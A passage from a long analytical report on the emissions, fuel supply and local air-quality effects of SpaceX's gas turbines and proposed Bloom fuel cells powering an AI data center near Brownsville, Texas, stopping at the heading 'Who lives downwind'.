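TechCrunch also gave a NOx figure of 244 tons a year for the eight turbines that it described as part of the original 35. 凤凰网科技 warns against treating this figure as part of the 248.86-ton cap, because it is a separate estimate. If it were part of the cap and TechCrunch's description were right, less than 5 tons would remain for the other 27 turbines.

The 244 tons probably refers to the eight permanent turbines. Running all year at full output, they would generate about 6.2 million megawatt-hours, and emitting 244 tons of NOx in the process would mean a concentration of about 2 ppm, almost the same as for the cap. The temporary turbines are much smaller, so eight of them would have to emit at 7 to 12 ppm, depending on the model, to reach 244 tons. That is possible only if they had no effective SCR. They would also use up almost all of the site's allowance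 while supplying at most 220 MW.

If this reading is correct, replacing the turbines would not much reduce the NOx that SpaceX could release. Fewer, larger turbines would be easier to monitor and to fit with SCR, but at full output their emissions would still be within a few tons of the same threshold.

### Pollutants with no published total

The NOx cap appears to be the only reported annual limit for the turbines. For the other pollutants, the best available guide is the limits that comparable plants have applied for or received.

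The 250-ton threshold also applies to carbon monoxide. To stay below it while running at full output all year, the turbines would have to average no more than about 3.4 ppm. At 25 ppm, the level proposed in Port Arthur, they would emit more than 1,800 tons a year. SpaceX would therefore need either far cleaner combustion or a second catalyst, which operators often install alongside SCR. This catalyst turns carbon monoxide into carbon dioxide and destroys some of the formaldehyde.

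Inside Climate News reports that Texas authorized a 519 MW gas plant, which Misae Gas Power plans for a data center outside San Antonio, to emit 133 tons of particles and 10 tons of formaldehyde a year. Scaled up to SpaceX's 748 MW, that would be about 190 tons of particles and 14 tons of formaldehyde. The formaldehyde estimate is less reliable because Misae would use 206 small gas generators instead of turbines, and the two produce quite different amounts of formaldehyde before any treatment. SpaceX's figure could be well above or below 14 tons.

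The turbines could emit more ammonia than NOx. Inside Climate News also reports that the air permit for the 1.2 GW Sandow Lakes plant, east of Austin, would authorize 460 tons of ammonia a year. At the same rate per gigawatt, SpaceX's turbines would release nearly 290 tons a year, compared with a NOx cap of just under 249 tons. The actual amount depends on how much ammonia SpaceX injects and how well it maintains the catalyst. Low NOx alone doesn't make the exhaust clean, because ammonia also helps form fine particles in the air.

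Two estimates, scaled to 748 MW, both give total emissions of slightly more than 800 tons a year. The first comes from xAI's permit application for 41 permanent turbines in Southaven, which listed more than 1,300 tons a year of harmful pollutants, according to Floodlight's *Mississippi regulators greenlight xAI’s Southaven power plant despite strong public opposition*. xAI puts that plant's capacity at 1.2 GW. The second is the Environmental Integrity Project's total of 159,142 tons for all 74 plants. NOx would make up less than a third of the 800 tons, but it gets most of the attention because it usually determines which permit a gas plant needs.

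These figures are all upper limits, and a plant can emit much less. At Stargate, a data center built for OpenAI, the permits for 10 turbines and 62 diesel generators allow over 1.6 million tons of greenhouse gases a year, plus about 1,000 tons of other pollutants, according to Floodlight's *This permit, common for dry cleaners, is now being used*. The site's developer, Crusoe, described the turbines as backup. If so, Stargate's actual emissions should be a small fraction of those totals. SpaceX's turbines are less likely to stay so far below their limits because they would be the main power supply, at least until another source, such as fuel cells, took over part of the load.

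### Carbon dioxide

Carbon dioxide emissions are simpler to calculate, because nearly all the carbon in the gas becomes carbon dioxide. Burning a million Btu of natural gas releases about 117 pounds of it. At a heat rate of 10 million Btu per megawatt-hour, the 35 turbines running at full output for a year would burn 65.5 trillion Btu of gas and release about 3.8 million tons of carbon dioxide. At 11 million Btu per megawatt-hour, they would release about 4.2 million tons.

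Figures for other plants support the estimate. Floodlight reports that xAI's application for the Southaven plant gave emissions of more than 6 million tons of greenhouse gases a year, or about 3.7 million tons when scaled to 748 MW. Scaled the same way, the average for the plants that the Environmental Integrity Project counted is about 3.5 million tons. That group equates its national total of nearly 662 million tons to the yearly emissions of 140 million cars and trucks. By the same ratio, SpaceX's turbines at full output would emit as much as about 800,000 vehicles.

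The likely figure is lower, because the turbines wouldn't all run at full power. If they averaged 600 MW, they would release about 3.1 million tons of carbon dioxide. If their exhaust averaged 5 ppm of NOx, the NOx cap would limit them to about 1.6 million tons. Among the permit terms reported so far, only the NOx cap limits carbon dioxide. SCR removes NOx but not carbon dioxide, so better SCR would let the turbines run longer and release more carbon dioxide under the same cap.

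Switching to the permanent turbines probably wouldn't help the climate either. The 7E is an old and fairly inefficient design. At a heat rate of 11 million Btu per megawatt-hour, eight of them at full output would release about 4 million tons a year. That is slightly more than the headline estimate for the 35 machines they replace, even though the new plant would be slightly smaller. A combined-cycle plant with a heat rate of 7 million Btu could make the same electricity while releasing about 2.5 million tons. Operators can convert turbines of this size to combined cycle later by adding boilers and a steam turbine, but the final configuration SpaceX registered includes only the eight gas turbines.

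## The fuel cells and what they would emit

SpaceX's fuel cells would emit much less NOx than its turbines, but several times as much carbon dioxide because the installation would be so large. The company expects 57 tons of NOx a year from about 4.3 GW of fuel cells, less than a quarter of what its permit allows from turbines with about a sixth of the capacity. At full output, the fuel cells would release roughly 13 to 16 million tons of carbon dioxide a year, based on emission rates that Bloom Energy, the manufacturer, has published for earlier models.

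### The application

SpaceX applied to TCEQ on 13 November. The application became public on 30 November, when Bloomberg reported on a copy obtained through a public records request, according to Voltgrid News' *SpaceX Starbase Permit Request Lists 4.3 GW of Bloom Energy Fuel Cells* (2026). TCEQ was still reviewing the application as of 6 December.

The "more than 13,000 fuel cells" in news reports are cabinets, each holding many individual cells. Bloom rates its Energy Server 6.5 at 325 kilowatts, so 4.3 GW would take about 13,200 of them.

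凤凰网科技 gives SpaceX's expected emissions of three pollutants. The last column below spreads each total over a year at full output, which is how companies normally calculate emissions for a permit.

| Pollutant | Tons a year | Pounds per megawatt-hour |
|---|---|---|
| NOx | 57 | 0.003 |
| Volatile organic compounds | 188 | 0.010 |
| Carbon monoxide | 245 | 0.013 |

Volatile organic compounds are carbon-based gases, many of which help form ozone. Carbon monoxide limits the size of the installation, because the expected 245 tons is 5 tons below the federal threshold for stricter review. At the same rate per cabinet, SpaceX could add about 270 cabinets, or 88 MW, before reaching that threshold. If the equipment emitted just over 2 percent more carbon monoxide than SpaceX expects, the plant would cross the threshold without any added cabinets.

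Neither SpaceX nor Bloom has confirmed a supply contract or disclosed a price or delivery schedule. Bloom's shares still rose 18 percent on the day of the Bloomberg report. The application is good evidence that SpaceX wants Bloom's equipment, but a permit would not require it to buy any.

An order for 4.3 GW would be larger than any agreement Bloom has announced. According to Voltgrid News, Oracle intends to buy up to 2.8 GW and has contracted for 1.2 GW of that. NTT DATA has an agreement for 900 MW, with shipments starting in 2027. Because Bloom also has to supply these customers, it would probably deliver SpaceX's fuel cells over several years. The estimate of 13 to 16 million tons of carbon dioxide therefore applies to the finished installation, and emissions would be lower in the first years.

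### Whether they would replace the turbines

Public records do not establish whether the fuel cells would replace the turbines or add to them, but the limited evidence suggests they would add to them. SpaceX has told the state that the two projects are economically independent, which it would be unlikely to say if one were replacing the other. The turbine registration also already lists eight larger turbines as the replacement for the 35 temporary units.

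SpaceX could still decide to run the temporary turbines while Bloom delivers the fuel cells and never install the permanent ones. That would fit the shortage of large turbines, but neither application commits SpaceX to it, as far as anyone has reported.

If the fuel cells replaced the turbines, the finished site would release about 13 to 16 million tons of carbon dioxide a year at full output. If both ran, it would release about 17 to 20 million. NOx emissions would be 57 tons from the fuel cells alone and up to 306 tons from both. The combined total is above the 250-ton threshold, so it matters whether the state counts the two projects together.

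### How a solid oxide fuel cell works

A fuel cell is more like a battery than an engine. It gets electricity directly from a chemical reaction, but unlike a battery it keeps running for as long as it has fuel and air. The "solid oxide" is a thin ceramic layer, usually made mostly of zirconium oxide, with fuel on one side and air on the other. At roughly 700 to 900°C, electrically charged oxygen atoms, called oxygen ions, can move through the ceramic, while electrons can't. With natural gas as the fuel, the process runs like this:

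1. A filter removes sulfur from the gas, because sulfur would damage the catalysts inside.
2. The gas, which is mostly methane, meets hot steam over a nickel catalyst. They react to form hydrogen and carbon monoxide. Engineers call this step reforming.
3. On the air side, oxygen molecules pick up electrons and become oxygen ions.
4. The ions cross the ceramic to the fuel side.
5. There they combine with the hydrogen to make water, and with the carbon monoxide to make carbon dioxide. Both reactions release electrons.
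6. The electrons can't return through the ceramic, so they travel around an external circuit to the air side. This flow is the electric current.
7. A small part of the fuel passes through unused. The unit burns it with leftover air, and the heat keeps the cells hot and drives the reforming.

A single cell produces less than one volt, so the manufacturer stacks many together. Electronics then turn the direct current into the alternating current that most electrical equipment uses.

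Oracle's *How fuel cells work* (2026) describes the process as generating electricity without combustion. That is accurate for the steps that produce the current, but the last step burns leftover fuel. This burning would probably produce much of the carbon monoxide in SpaceX's figures and some of the volatile organic compounds, since a little fuel always escapes without burning completely.

### Why NOx falls and carbon dioxide doesn't

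Solid oxide fuel cells produce very little NOx because they run hundreds of degrees cooler than the flame in a turbine, and even their leftover fuel usually burns below the temperature at which NOx forms quickly.

SpaceX's figures for the fuel cells work out to about 0.003 pounds of NOx per megawatt-hour, about one twenty-fifth of the average rate that the turbines' cap allows at full output. At the capped rate, 4.3 GW of turbines would emit about 1,430 tons a year, compared with 57 tons from the fuel cells. The fuel cells also need no ammonia to clean their exhaust.

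Carbon dioxide is different because it comes from the fuel itself. Taken together, the steps inside a fuel cell have the same result as burning methane:

CH₄ + 2O₂ → CO₂ + 2H₂O

Nearly all the carbon in methane leaves as carbon dioxide, whether the gas burns or reacts in a ceramic fuel cell. So a fuel cell can lower carbon dioxide emissions only by getting more electricity from the same amount of gas.

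Solid oxide cells convert gas to electricity efficiently. Bloom's past data sheets listed carbon dioxide emissions of roughly 680 to 830 pounds per megawatt-hour. At 117 pounds of carbon dioxide per million Btu of gas, the cells would use about 5.8 to 7.1 million Btu of gas per megawatt-hour. They would turn 48 to 59 percent of the gas's energy into electricity, compared with about 34 percent for a simple-cycle turbine.

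The yearly total follows from those rates:

- Running at full output for all 8,760 hours of a year, 4.3 GW of fuel cells would generate about 37.7 million megawatt-hours.
- At 680 pounds of carbon dioxide per megawatt-hour, they would release 12.8 million tons.
- At 830 pounds, they would release 15.6 million tons.

About 2.7 to 3.3 million cars and trucks emit this much in a year, by the ratio the Environmental Integrity Project uses. If SpaceX kept some units as spares and averaged 80 percent of full output, the range would be about 10 to 12.5 million tons. These totals exclude methane that leaks from wells and pipelines before the gas reaches the site.

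Carbon dioxide would be easier to capture from the fuel cells than from turbines, which mix it into a large volume of hot air. A fuel cell's ceramic layer keeps most of the air separate from the fuel. If the designer also keeps the two exhaust streams apart, the fuel side gives off mainly steam and carbon dioxide, and condensing the steam leaves fairly pure carbon dioxide. Someone would still have to compress the gas, transport it and store it underground, and there is no sign that SpaceX plans to do so.

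### How aging changes the figures

Much of the gap between 680 and 830 pounds comes from aging. Over thousands of hours at high temperature, the nickel particles in the cells clump together and other materials deteriorate. This lowers the voltage, so the same amount of gas yields less electricity. To keep output steady, the operator has to feed in more gas, which raises carbon dioxide emissions. A unit at the top of Bloom's range uses about 22 percent more fuel than one at the bottom.

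The solution is to replace the stacks of cells, typically after about five years. In an installation this size, SpaceX would have to replace those in around 2,600 cabinets a year, or about seven a day. If it spread the work evenly, the site would have a mix of old and new cells and would release around 14 million tons of carbon dioxide a year at full output. If it delayed replacements to save money or because Bloom had no stacks to spare, the total would rise toward 16 million.

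Aging could also affect the permit, because a less efficient cell uses more fuel for the same output and may release more carbon monoxide. With a margin of only about 2 percent, it would be useful to know whether SpaceX's estimate of 245 tons assumes new or old cells. Emissions would also be harder to check than at the turbines, because an inspector can test 35 exhaust stacks individually but would probably have to sample the 13,000 cabinets.

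### Compared with the turbines and other Texas projects

The table compares the fuel cells with the 35 temporary turbines, assuming both run at full output all year. The carbon dioxide figures are estimates, and the turbine NOx figures are the maximum the permit allows.

| | Fuel cells | 35 turbines |
|---|---|---|
| Capacity | 4.3 GW | 748 MW |
| Status on 6 December 2026 | Under review | Permitted |
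| Carbon dioxide per megawatt-hour | 680–830 lb | 1,170–1,290 lb |
| Carbon dioxide a year | 12.8–15.6 million tons | 3.8–4.2 million tons |
| NOx per megawatt-hour | 0.003 lb | 0.076 lb |
| NOx a year | 57 tons | 248.86 tons |

For the same amount of electricity, the fuel cells would release at least 29 percent, and perhaps as much as 47 percent, less carbon dioxide than the turbines. If SpaceX used 748 MW of fuel cells instead of the 35 turbines, it would avoid at least 1.1 million tons of carbon dioxide a year and cut NOx to about 10 tons.

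Fuel cells have a much smaller climate advantage over a combined-cycle plant. At a heat rate of 7 million Btu per megawatt-hour, such a plant releases about 820 pounds of carbon dioxide per megawatt-hour, about the same as aging fuel cells. New fuel cells would emit about 17 percent less. The case for choosing fuel cells over such a plant therefore depends more on local air pollution and construction time than on carbon dioxide.

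Texas has already permitted a larger source of greenhouse gases for data centers. GW Ranch, Pacifico Energy's project in Pecos County, holds the country's largest air pollution permit, which allows up to 33 million tons of greenhouse gases a year, according to The Texas Tribune. The newspaper equates that to nearly 5 percent of Canada's annual emissions. SpaceX's fuel cells at full output would release a little under half of the GW Ranch limit, and the turbines would bring the site's total to 50 to 60 percent.

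The Stargate data center in Abilene is much smaller than either project. Its on-site gas plant has a capacity of 360 MW, according to Floodlight's *This permit, common for dry cleaners*.

Dividing each total by capacity gives a rough comparison:

| Project | Gas-fueled capacity | Greenhouse gases a year | Tons per GW |
|---|---|---|---|
| GW Ranch | 7.65 GW | 33 million tons, permitted | 4.3 million |
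| SpaceX fuel cells | 4.3 GW | 12.8–15.6 million tons, estimated | 3.0–3.6 million |
| SpaceX turbines | 0.75 GW | 3.8–4.2 million tons, estimated | 5.1–5.6 million |
| Stargate | 0.36 GW | 1.6 million tons, permitted | 4.4 million |

The permit limits in the table are not quite comparable with the carbon dioxide estimates, because they include other greenhouse gases, and Stargate's also cover its diesel generators. Still, the fuel cells have the lowest figure by a clear margin, and SpaceX's turbines have the highest.

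According to Global Energy Monitor, a nonprofit that tracks energy projects, developers in Texas are planning more than 80 GW of new gas power plants, more than in any country except China. Roughly half of that capacity would serve only data centers. Jenny Martos, who wrote the group's report, told the Tribune that the trend risks "locking in fossil fuel for the foreseeable future". SpaceX's fuel cells would equal about a tenth of the capacity planned for data centers. They are probably easier to retire than a conventional power plant, because the cells wear out within years and an owner could stop replacing them. But an off-grid data center would need another source of power first.

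### Project Jupiter and the argument over "cleaner"

Oracle has already made a similar choice in New Mexico, where fuel cells clearly replaced turbines in the plans for Project Jupiter, an AI data center campus in Doña Ana County, south of Las Cruces. The first design relied on gas turbines and diesel generators. In April, Oracle (2026) and the developer, BorderPlex Digital Assets, announced that up to 2.45 GW of Bloom fuel cells would replace both and power the whole campus.

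Bloom said replacing gas turbines with fuel cells should cut Project Jupiter's NOx emissions by about 92 percent, according to Microgrid Knowledge's *Project Jupiter Ditches Gas Turbines for Fuel Cell Microgrid to Power AI*. The claim is plausible, because SpaceX's figures imply a cut of about 96 percent for fuel cells compared with turbines of the same total capacity.

The dispute continued after the announcement. Residents and environmentalists had raised concerns about air quality and water, and by June Oracle was also responding to questions about toxic chemicals. Pitcock (2026), a senior vice president at Oracle, wrote in *Setting the Record Straight on Fuel Cells and Toxic Chemicals* that fuel cells do not create them and that the change should lower local emissions compared with conventional power plants that burn fuel.

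The claim about local emissions is well supported, but the one about toxic chemicals needs qualification. SpaceX expects its fuel cells to emit 245 tons of carbon monoxide a year, so the exhaust isn't just steam and carbon dioxide. Carbon monoxide is poisonous, but outdoors it usually disperses to harmless levels, so this figure is not evidence of danger to neighbors. The filters that remove sulfur can also collect benzene, a cancer-causing chemical found in small amounts in natural gas, so the operator has to dispose of used filters safely.

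Oracle also points out that hospitals, college campuses and data centers have used Bloom's fuel cells for nearly two decades. That record is good evidence that people can live and work near the equipment, but weaker evidence that they can do so near thousands of cabinets in one place, because emissions that are trivial from one cabinet can add up.

The companies also cite low water use. Bloom says its fuel cells use less water than gas turbines, which makes sense because the system can reuse the steam they produce for reforming. But Project Jupiter's low water use also depends on cooling its computers with a closed-loop system that does not evaporate water. SpaceX could buy fuel cells for Texas without adopting that cooling system.

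People disagree over whether fuel cells are "cleaner" partly because they use different comparisons. Fuel cells produce much less local air pollution than turbines and are moderately better for the climate per megawatt-hour. Compared with no power plant, or with a wind or solar plant, they are a large new source of carbon dioxide. The method used for SpaceX gives an estimate of about 7 to 9 million tons of carbon dioxide a year for Project Jupiter's 2.45 GW at full output.

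Oracle's argument is also stronger than the one SpaceX could make, because the fuel cells in New Mexico replaced equipment that would have polluted more. Texas regulators approved SpaceX's turbines three days after the company applied for the fuel cells, and SpaceX has not said it will give up either. Unless it gives up one of them, the fuel cells would add to the turbines' pollution, even if each cell emits little.

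### How far this is from hydrogen power

SpaceX's fuel cells would run on natural gas, although people often associate fuel cells with hydrogen. Each unit would make hydrogen internally and use it almost immediately. Hydrogen produces no carbon dioxide when it reacts with oxygen, but the natural gas would already have brought carbon into the unit. Hydrogen Fuel News covered the application in *SpaceX's Ambitious AI Data Center Project at Starbase* (Kilgore, 2026), which it filed under "Sustainable Data centers".

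Solid oxide cells can run on pure hydrogen if the manufacturer adapts them, and their main exhaust is then water vapor. Getting enough hydrogen would be difficult. Running 4.3 GW all year would take about 2 million metric tons, roughly a fifth of current US production, if the cells turned 55 percent of the hydrogen's energy into electricity. Most US hydrogen is made from natural gas through the same reforming reaction, so buying it would mostly move the carbon dioxide emissions somewhere else.

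Making the hydrogen from water with clean electricity would avoid those emissions, but supplying 4.3 GW of fuel cells this way would take nearly 12 GW of constant power. A company with that much clean electricity would do far better to run the data center on it directly. Hydrogen could be useful for storing surplus solar or wind power, but it is unlikely to be the everyday fuel for a site this large any time soon.

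## Where the natural gas could come from

SpaceX does not appear to have named a gas supplier or a pipeline for the site. The most likely source is Valley Crossing, a large pipeline that already reaches the Port of Brownsville, although other customers have claims on most of its capacity. The turbines would need only a small share of what a pipeline that size can carry, but the fuel cells would need about as much gas as a small export terminal.

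### How much gas the plant would need

The gas industry measures daily flows in billions of cubic feet (Bcf). At full output, the plant's needs work out like this:

- In a day, 748 MW of turbines would generate about 18,000 megawatt-hours. At a heat rate of 10 million Btu per megawatt-hour, that takes about 180 billion Btu of gas.
- A cubic foot of pipeline gas contains about 1,036 Btu, so the turbines would burn about 0.17 Bcf a day.
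- In a day, 4.3 GW of fuel cells would generate about 103,000 megawatt-hours. At 5.8 to 7.1 million Btu per megawatt-hour, depending on the age of the cells, they would use about 0.6 to 0.7 Bcf.

If SpaceX ran both, the site would use 0.75 to 0.88 Bcf a day. The table compares these amounts with the big pipelines and gas buyers at the port. LNG is liquefied natural gas, which exporters chill to about −162°C so that it fits in a ship.

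| Pipeline or user | Bcf a day |
|---|---|
| SpaceX turbines | 0.17 |
| SpaceX fuel cells | 0.6–0.7 |
| Texas LNG, a planned export terminal | 0.72 |
| Valley Crossing pipeline, before expansion | 2.6 |
| Rio Bravo pipeline | 4.5 |
| Rio Grande LNG, an export terminal, including planned expansion | 6.3 |

The turbines would take less than 7 percent of Valley Crossing's present capacity, and the fuel cells roughly a quarter.

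### The pipelines near the port

Valley Crossing is the obvious candidate because it is already running and ends at the port, next to the site. Enbridge, a Canadian pipeline company, owns and operates the line, which carries gas from South Texas to customers in Mexico (EnergyNow, 2021). It starts 160 miles away at Agua Dulce, a hub near Corpus Christi where ten major pipeline systems meet, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *Texas LNG, Enbridge to expand Valley Crossing pipeline*. In the Gulf it joins a 450-mile Mexican pipeline to form what Energy Job Shop calls the biggest gas link between the two countries.

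Mexico's state electricity company reserved the line's original capacity under a long-term contract, though it has not always used the full amount. Enbridge has agreed to expand the line by 0.72 Bcf a day, but it has committed the added capacity to Texas LNG for at least 20 years. Although all of this capacity is under contract, SpaceX could buy some that another customer doesn't need, or pay Enbridge to add more compressors, which push more gas through the same pipe.

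Rio Bravo is larger, but its developers designed it for a single customer, Rio Grande LNG, which NextDecade is building at the port. *Most planned natural gas pipeline capacity additions in 2026 and 2027 originate* (Munoz-Cortijo and Dyl, 2026) reported in May that NextDecade was aiming to have the 138-mile pipeline in service in the second half of this year. NextDecade first planned the pipeline and sold the project to Enbridge in 2020. In 2024 Enbridge moved the pipeline into a joint venture in which it holds 19 percent.

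In July that venture approved a second line to the same terminal, with up to 2.6 Bcf a day of capacity, according to Enbridge's *Bay Runner Twin* (2026). The new line is named after Bay Runner, a pipeline already under construction along the same route. Bay Runner is probably a newer name for Rio Bravo, which would make them one source of gas rather than two.

If that is right, the two lines could deliver about 7.1 Bcf a day. Rio Grande LNG would export up to 6.3 Bcf and use perhaps another 8 to 10 percent to run its own equipment. The remaining 0.2 Bcf or so would be enough for SpaceX's turbines but not for its fuel cells. The lines should have more spare capacity in the first few years, because the terminal doesn't expect to ship anything until 2027 and would add some of its processing units later.

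Some developers name a gas supplier much earlier than SpaceX has. CloudBurst, which plans a data center near San Marcos, Texas, announced a long-term agreement with the pipeline company Energy Transfer before it had committed to building, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *Energy Transfer signs deal to provide natural gas to proposed data center* (2025). The deal covers up to about 0.43 Bcf a day of "firm" gas, which the supplier must deliver except in an emergency. A cheaper "interruptible" contract lets the pipeline company cut a customer off when pipeline space is short. An off-grid data center would almost certainly want firm supply.

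A pipeline permit may eventually show SpaceX's gas source. The Railroad Commission of Texas, which regulates oil, gas and pipelines, requires permits for most lines. SpaceX has already begun installing turbines, so it would need a gas connection fairly soon.

### Starpipe

SpaceX plans to build its own eight-mile gas pipeline, called Starpipe, from the port to Starbase, but the stated purpose is to fuel rockets. A SpaceX affiliate, Lone Star Mineral Development, filed the plan with the Railroad Commission in May and expected the line to be in service by 26 January 2027, according to Reuters' *SpaceX plans to build ‘Starpipe’ natural gas pipeline to fuel Starship rockets* (2026). Construction was due to begin in July, but it is unclear whether it did.

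Each Starship launch uses about 630,000 gallons of liquid methane, which now arrives by truck. Each launch requires 63 tankers of methane and 111 of liquid oxygen, according to the unofficial website Live in the Future, so a gas pipeline would eliminate a little over a third of those deliveries. SpaceX also wants to build a plant at Starbase to liquefy the piped gas, according to a fuller version of the Reuters story in BIC Magazine.

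Starpipe almost certainly wouldn't reach the data center. The eight-mile pipeline would run east to Starbase from an 83-acre plot that SpaceX was negotiating to lease at the port. The data center site is about 13 miles west of the launch pad, so the pipeline would start a few miles east of the site. SpaceX could still supply both Starbase and the data center from one connection at the port. Stan Lindsey, an oil and gas consultant, told Reuters that Starpipe could draw on the Valley Crossing expansion, which would pass close to Starpipe's starting point. Enbridge did not comment.

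The pipe would be 16 inches across, a size that has encouraged speculation. A line that wide can usually carry 0.2 to 0.4 Bcf a day, depending on the pressure. One launch uses about 0.05 Bcf of methane, measured as gas, so the 25 launches a year that federal regulators now allow would use less than 2 percent of the pipe's capacity. The rest could supply the turbines, which would burn as much gas every day as three Starship launches, but not the fuel cells. Elon Musk's ambitions for Starship are enough to explain the size, though, because thousands of launches a year would fill the pipe.

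SpaceX may also try to produce its own gas. It has signed more than 100 oil and gas leases in Texas since 2023, and its president, Gwynne Shotwell, said in June that the company was looking into drilling. The land around the launch site isn't promising, as EnergyNow counted almost a dozen abandoned or dry wells nearby. Even a good shale gas well might produce 0.01 Bcf a day at first and lose more than half of that within a year. The turbines alone would need around 17 such wells at the start, and SpaceX would have to keep adding more.

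### How regulators oversee Starpipe

In issuing a pipeline permit, the Railroad Commission mainly checks who operates the line and whether it meets safety rules. It does not choose the route of a line within Texas or weigh its environmental effects against its benefits. Federal agencies get involved where construction affects wetlands or protected species. The US Army Corps of Engineers, which issues wetland permits, published SpaceX's plans for the liquefaction plant in August 2025.

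Critics have complained about gaps in this oversight since at least 2021, when the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) was reviewing a plan for Starbase that included a gas power station and rocket fuel production. Experts said the FAA's draft environmental assessment left out key details about where the gas would come from, according to *Elon Musk Needs Natural Gas, A Lot of It* (2021), a republished TechCrunch report. SpaceX later dropped the power station from that plan.

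Federal review may get weaker. In July the FAA proposed a rule that would let the transportation secretary waive requirements under 13 environmental laws, including the Endangered Species Act and the Clean Water Act, for commercial launches, according to Oil & Gas Watch's *SpaceX gets into gas pipeline business to fuel rockets as Trump relaxes*. Jim Moir, who heads a river protection group in Florida, was concerned about the waiver and SpaceX's wider expansion in the state, and told the outlet that the government was giving up public oversight to private companies. Katie Bauman of the Surfrider Foundation, a coastal conservation group, warned that a 32-mile gas pipeline SpaceX wants to build to Cape Canaveral could leak or rupture. Neither was talking about Starpipe, so their comments apply to it only by analogy.

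Under the proposed waiver, a pipeline's purpose has some legal importance. SpaceX could argue that a line for rocket fuel is part of its launch operations, but that argument would be much weaker for a line that supplies a data center.

### Competition and prices

SpaceX would use much less gas than the exporters. If Rio Grande LNG and Texas LNG are built in full and Valley Crossing runs at capacity, exports through the port area would take about 9.6 Bcf a day. SpaceX's turbines and fuel cells would add 8 to 9 percent to that. They would use less than 1 percent of the more than 100 Bcf of gas the US produces each day, so the project alone is unlikely to move national prices much.

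Local prices depend more on pipeline capacity. West Texas has so much gas that producers have at times paid buyers to take it, because their oil wells produce gas as a byproduct and the pipelines out of the region are full. The Blackcomb pipeline, which was starting up in July, can carry another 2.5 Bcf a day south from West Texas to Agua Dulce. But if the pipelines from Agua Dulce to Brownsville fill up, buyers around Brownsville will have to bid against each other, even if Agua Dulce has plenty of gas.

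SpaceX could afford to outbid many other gas buyers. At an illustrative price of $4 per million Btu, gas for the turbines at full output would cost about $260 million a year, and gas for the fuel cells roughly $900 million to $1.1 billion. A one-dollar rise in that price would add about $66 million a year to the turbines' fuel bill, a small sum for a $24 billion project. The same rise would matter more to a local factory, and it would also raise household electricity bills, because gas plants often set the price of power in Texas.

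### What would happen in a freeze

An off-grid gas plant needs a reliable fuel supply, and Texas's gas supply failed badly in February 2021. Wells and processing equipment froze during a winter storm, and the state's gas production fell by almost half. ERCOT's emergency blackouts then cut power to some of the equipment that moved gas to power plants, worsening the electricity shortage. Governor Greg Abbott restricted gas sales outside Texas, and northern Mexico also had blackouts. Texas has since required power plants and important gas facilities to prepare for cold weather, but the system has not faced another storm as severe.

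The data center would probably depend on one pipeline, at the far end of the system from most of the wells. A grid-connected site, by contrast, can also use power from nuclear, coal and wind plants. SpaceX's batteries might last for hours, but the 2021 shortage lasted for days. Going off-grid may not protect the site from a grid failure, because Enbridge plans to use electric motors for the compressors in the Valley Crossing expansion. If the motors lost power, less gas would reach the port.

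Underground storage would help, and Enbridge is adding 25 Bcf of it in Matagorda County, roughly 200 miles up the coast, to serve LNG exporters and power plants, according to its *‘The value of storage is on the rise’* (2026). That volume could supply SpaceX's turbines and fuel cells together for about a month if SpaceX had a contract for it and the connecting pipelines kept working.

A shutdown would mostly affect SpaceX, since training an AI model can stop and resume from a saved copy. The greater public concern is that the data center might keep running during a gas shortage. Texas rules give homes and hospitals priority in a shortage, but ERCOT's authority to make large customers cut demand doesn't cover an off-grid site. At full size, the plant would use enough gas to run about 5 GW of efficient power plants on the grid. Shutting it down early in a storm could help other people, if pipelines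 could carry the gas to plants that needed it.

### Methane leaks before the gas arrives

Natural gas is mostly methane, and some of it escapes from wells, processing plants and pipelines before it is burned. Ton for ton, methane from fossil fuels causes about 82 times as much warming as carbon dioxide over 20 years. Over 100 years the figure falls to about 30 times, because methane breaks down within a decade or so. SpaceX's air permits exclude this leakage because it happens elsewhere.

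Measured leak rates vary widely by region. *US oil and gas system emissions from nearly one million aerial site measurements* (Sherwin et al., 2024) combined aircraft surveys of six producing regions and found that about 3 percent of the gas escaped on average, roughly three times the government's official estimate. Regional rates ranged from 0.75 percent in a productive gas field to 9.6 percent in a fast-growing oil region. The surveys are several years old and do not cover the whole country, so today's average could be lower.

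The effect on SpaceX's plant takes a short calculation:

- Burning a million Btu of gas releases 117 pounds of carbon dioxide. That much gas contains about 42 pounds of methane.
- If 1 percent of the gas leaks on the way, about 0.42 pounds of methane escapes for each million Btu delivered.
- Over 20 years that has the same warming effect as 35 pounds of carbon dioxide, which adds 30 percent to the effect of burning the gas.

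| Leak rate | Added warming over 20 years | Added warming over 100 years |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 30% | 11% |
| 3% | 92% | 33% |

Measured by warming over 20 years, a 3 percent leak rate would nearly double the plant's effect on the climate. With the turbines at full output, leaks would add the equivalent of about 3.5 million tons of carbon dioxide a year to the 3.8 million from their exhaust. For the fuel cells, leaks would add the equivalent of 12 to 14 million tons. Fuel cells would still cause less leakage per megawatt-hour than turbines, because they need less gas.

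It is harder to say how much of this leakage SpaceX would cause. In West Texas, companies drill mainly for oil, and many of the leaks would happen even if the data center never opened. A new gas buyer might even reduce flaring, in which producers burn gas they can't sell. But more buyers and pipelines also make it easier to keep drilling for oil where a lack of pipelines would otherwise limit production. If SpaceX bought instead from a gas field with a leak rate of 0.75 percent, the added warming over 20 years would be about 22 percent.

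## What the pollution could do to air around Brownsville

SpaceX's turbines would probably affect average air quality only slightly in the towns downwind. A rough calculation suggests that 10 miles away they would add fine particles equal to about 1 percent of the federal limit. But Cameron County's air is already over that limit, and short peaks of nitrogen dioxide close to the site could be much more serious than the effect on average air quality. No review appears to have considered the turbines together with the gas export terminals and other new sources of pollution at the port.

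### How exhaust reaches the ground

Hot exhaust is lighter than the air around it, so it keeps rising after it leaves the stack, often by 100 metres or more. This helps people close to the site because the pollution can thin out before it comes down. A strong wind bends the plume over and limits its rise. If the stacks are short, as they usually are on mobile turbines, the wind can also drag exhaust down behind nearby buildings. This could happen often at Starbase, because SpaceX plans to put 35 turbines beside a very large data center.

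The time of day also affects how concentrated the pollution is. On a sunny afternoon, warm ground stirs the air, and pollution mixes through the lowest kilometre or so. On a calm night, the mixing layer near the ground may be less than 200 metres deep, so exhaust trapped in it stays much more concentrated. Exhaust above that layer passes overhead and can come down the next morning, when the sun gets the air mixing again.

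### Who lives downwind

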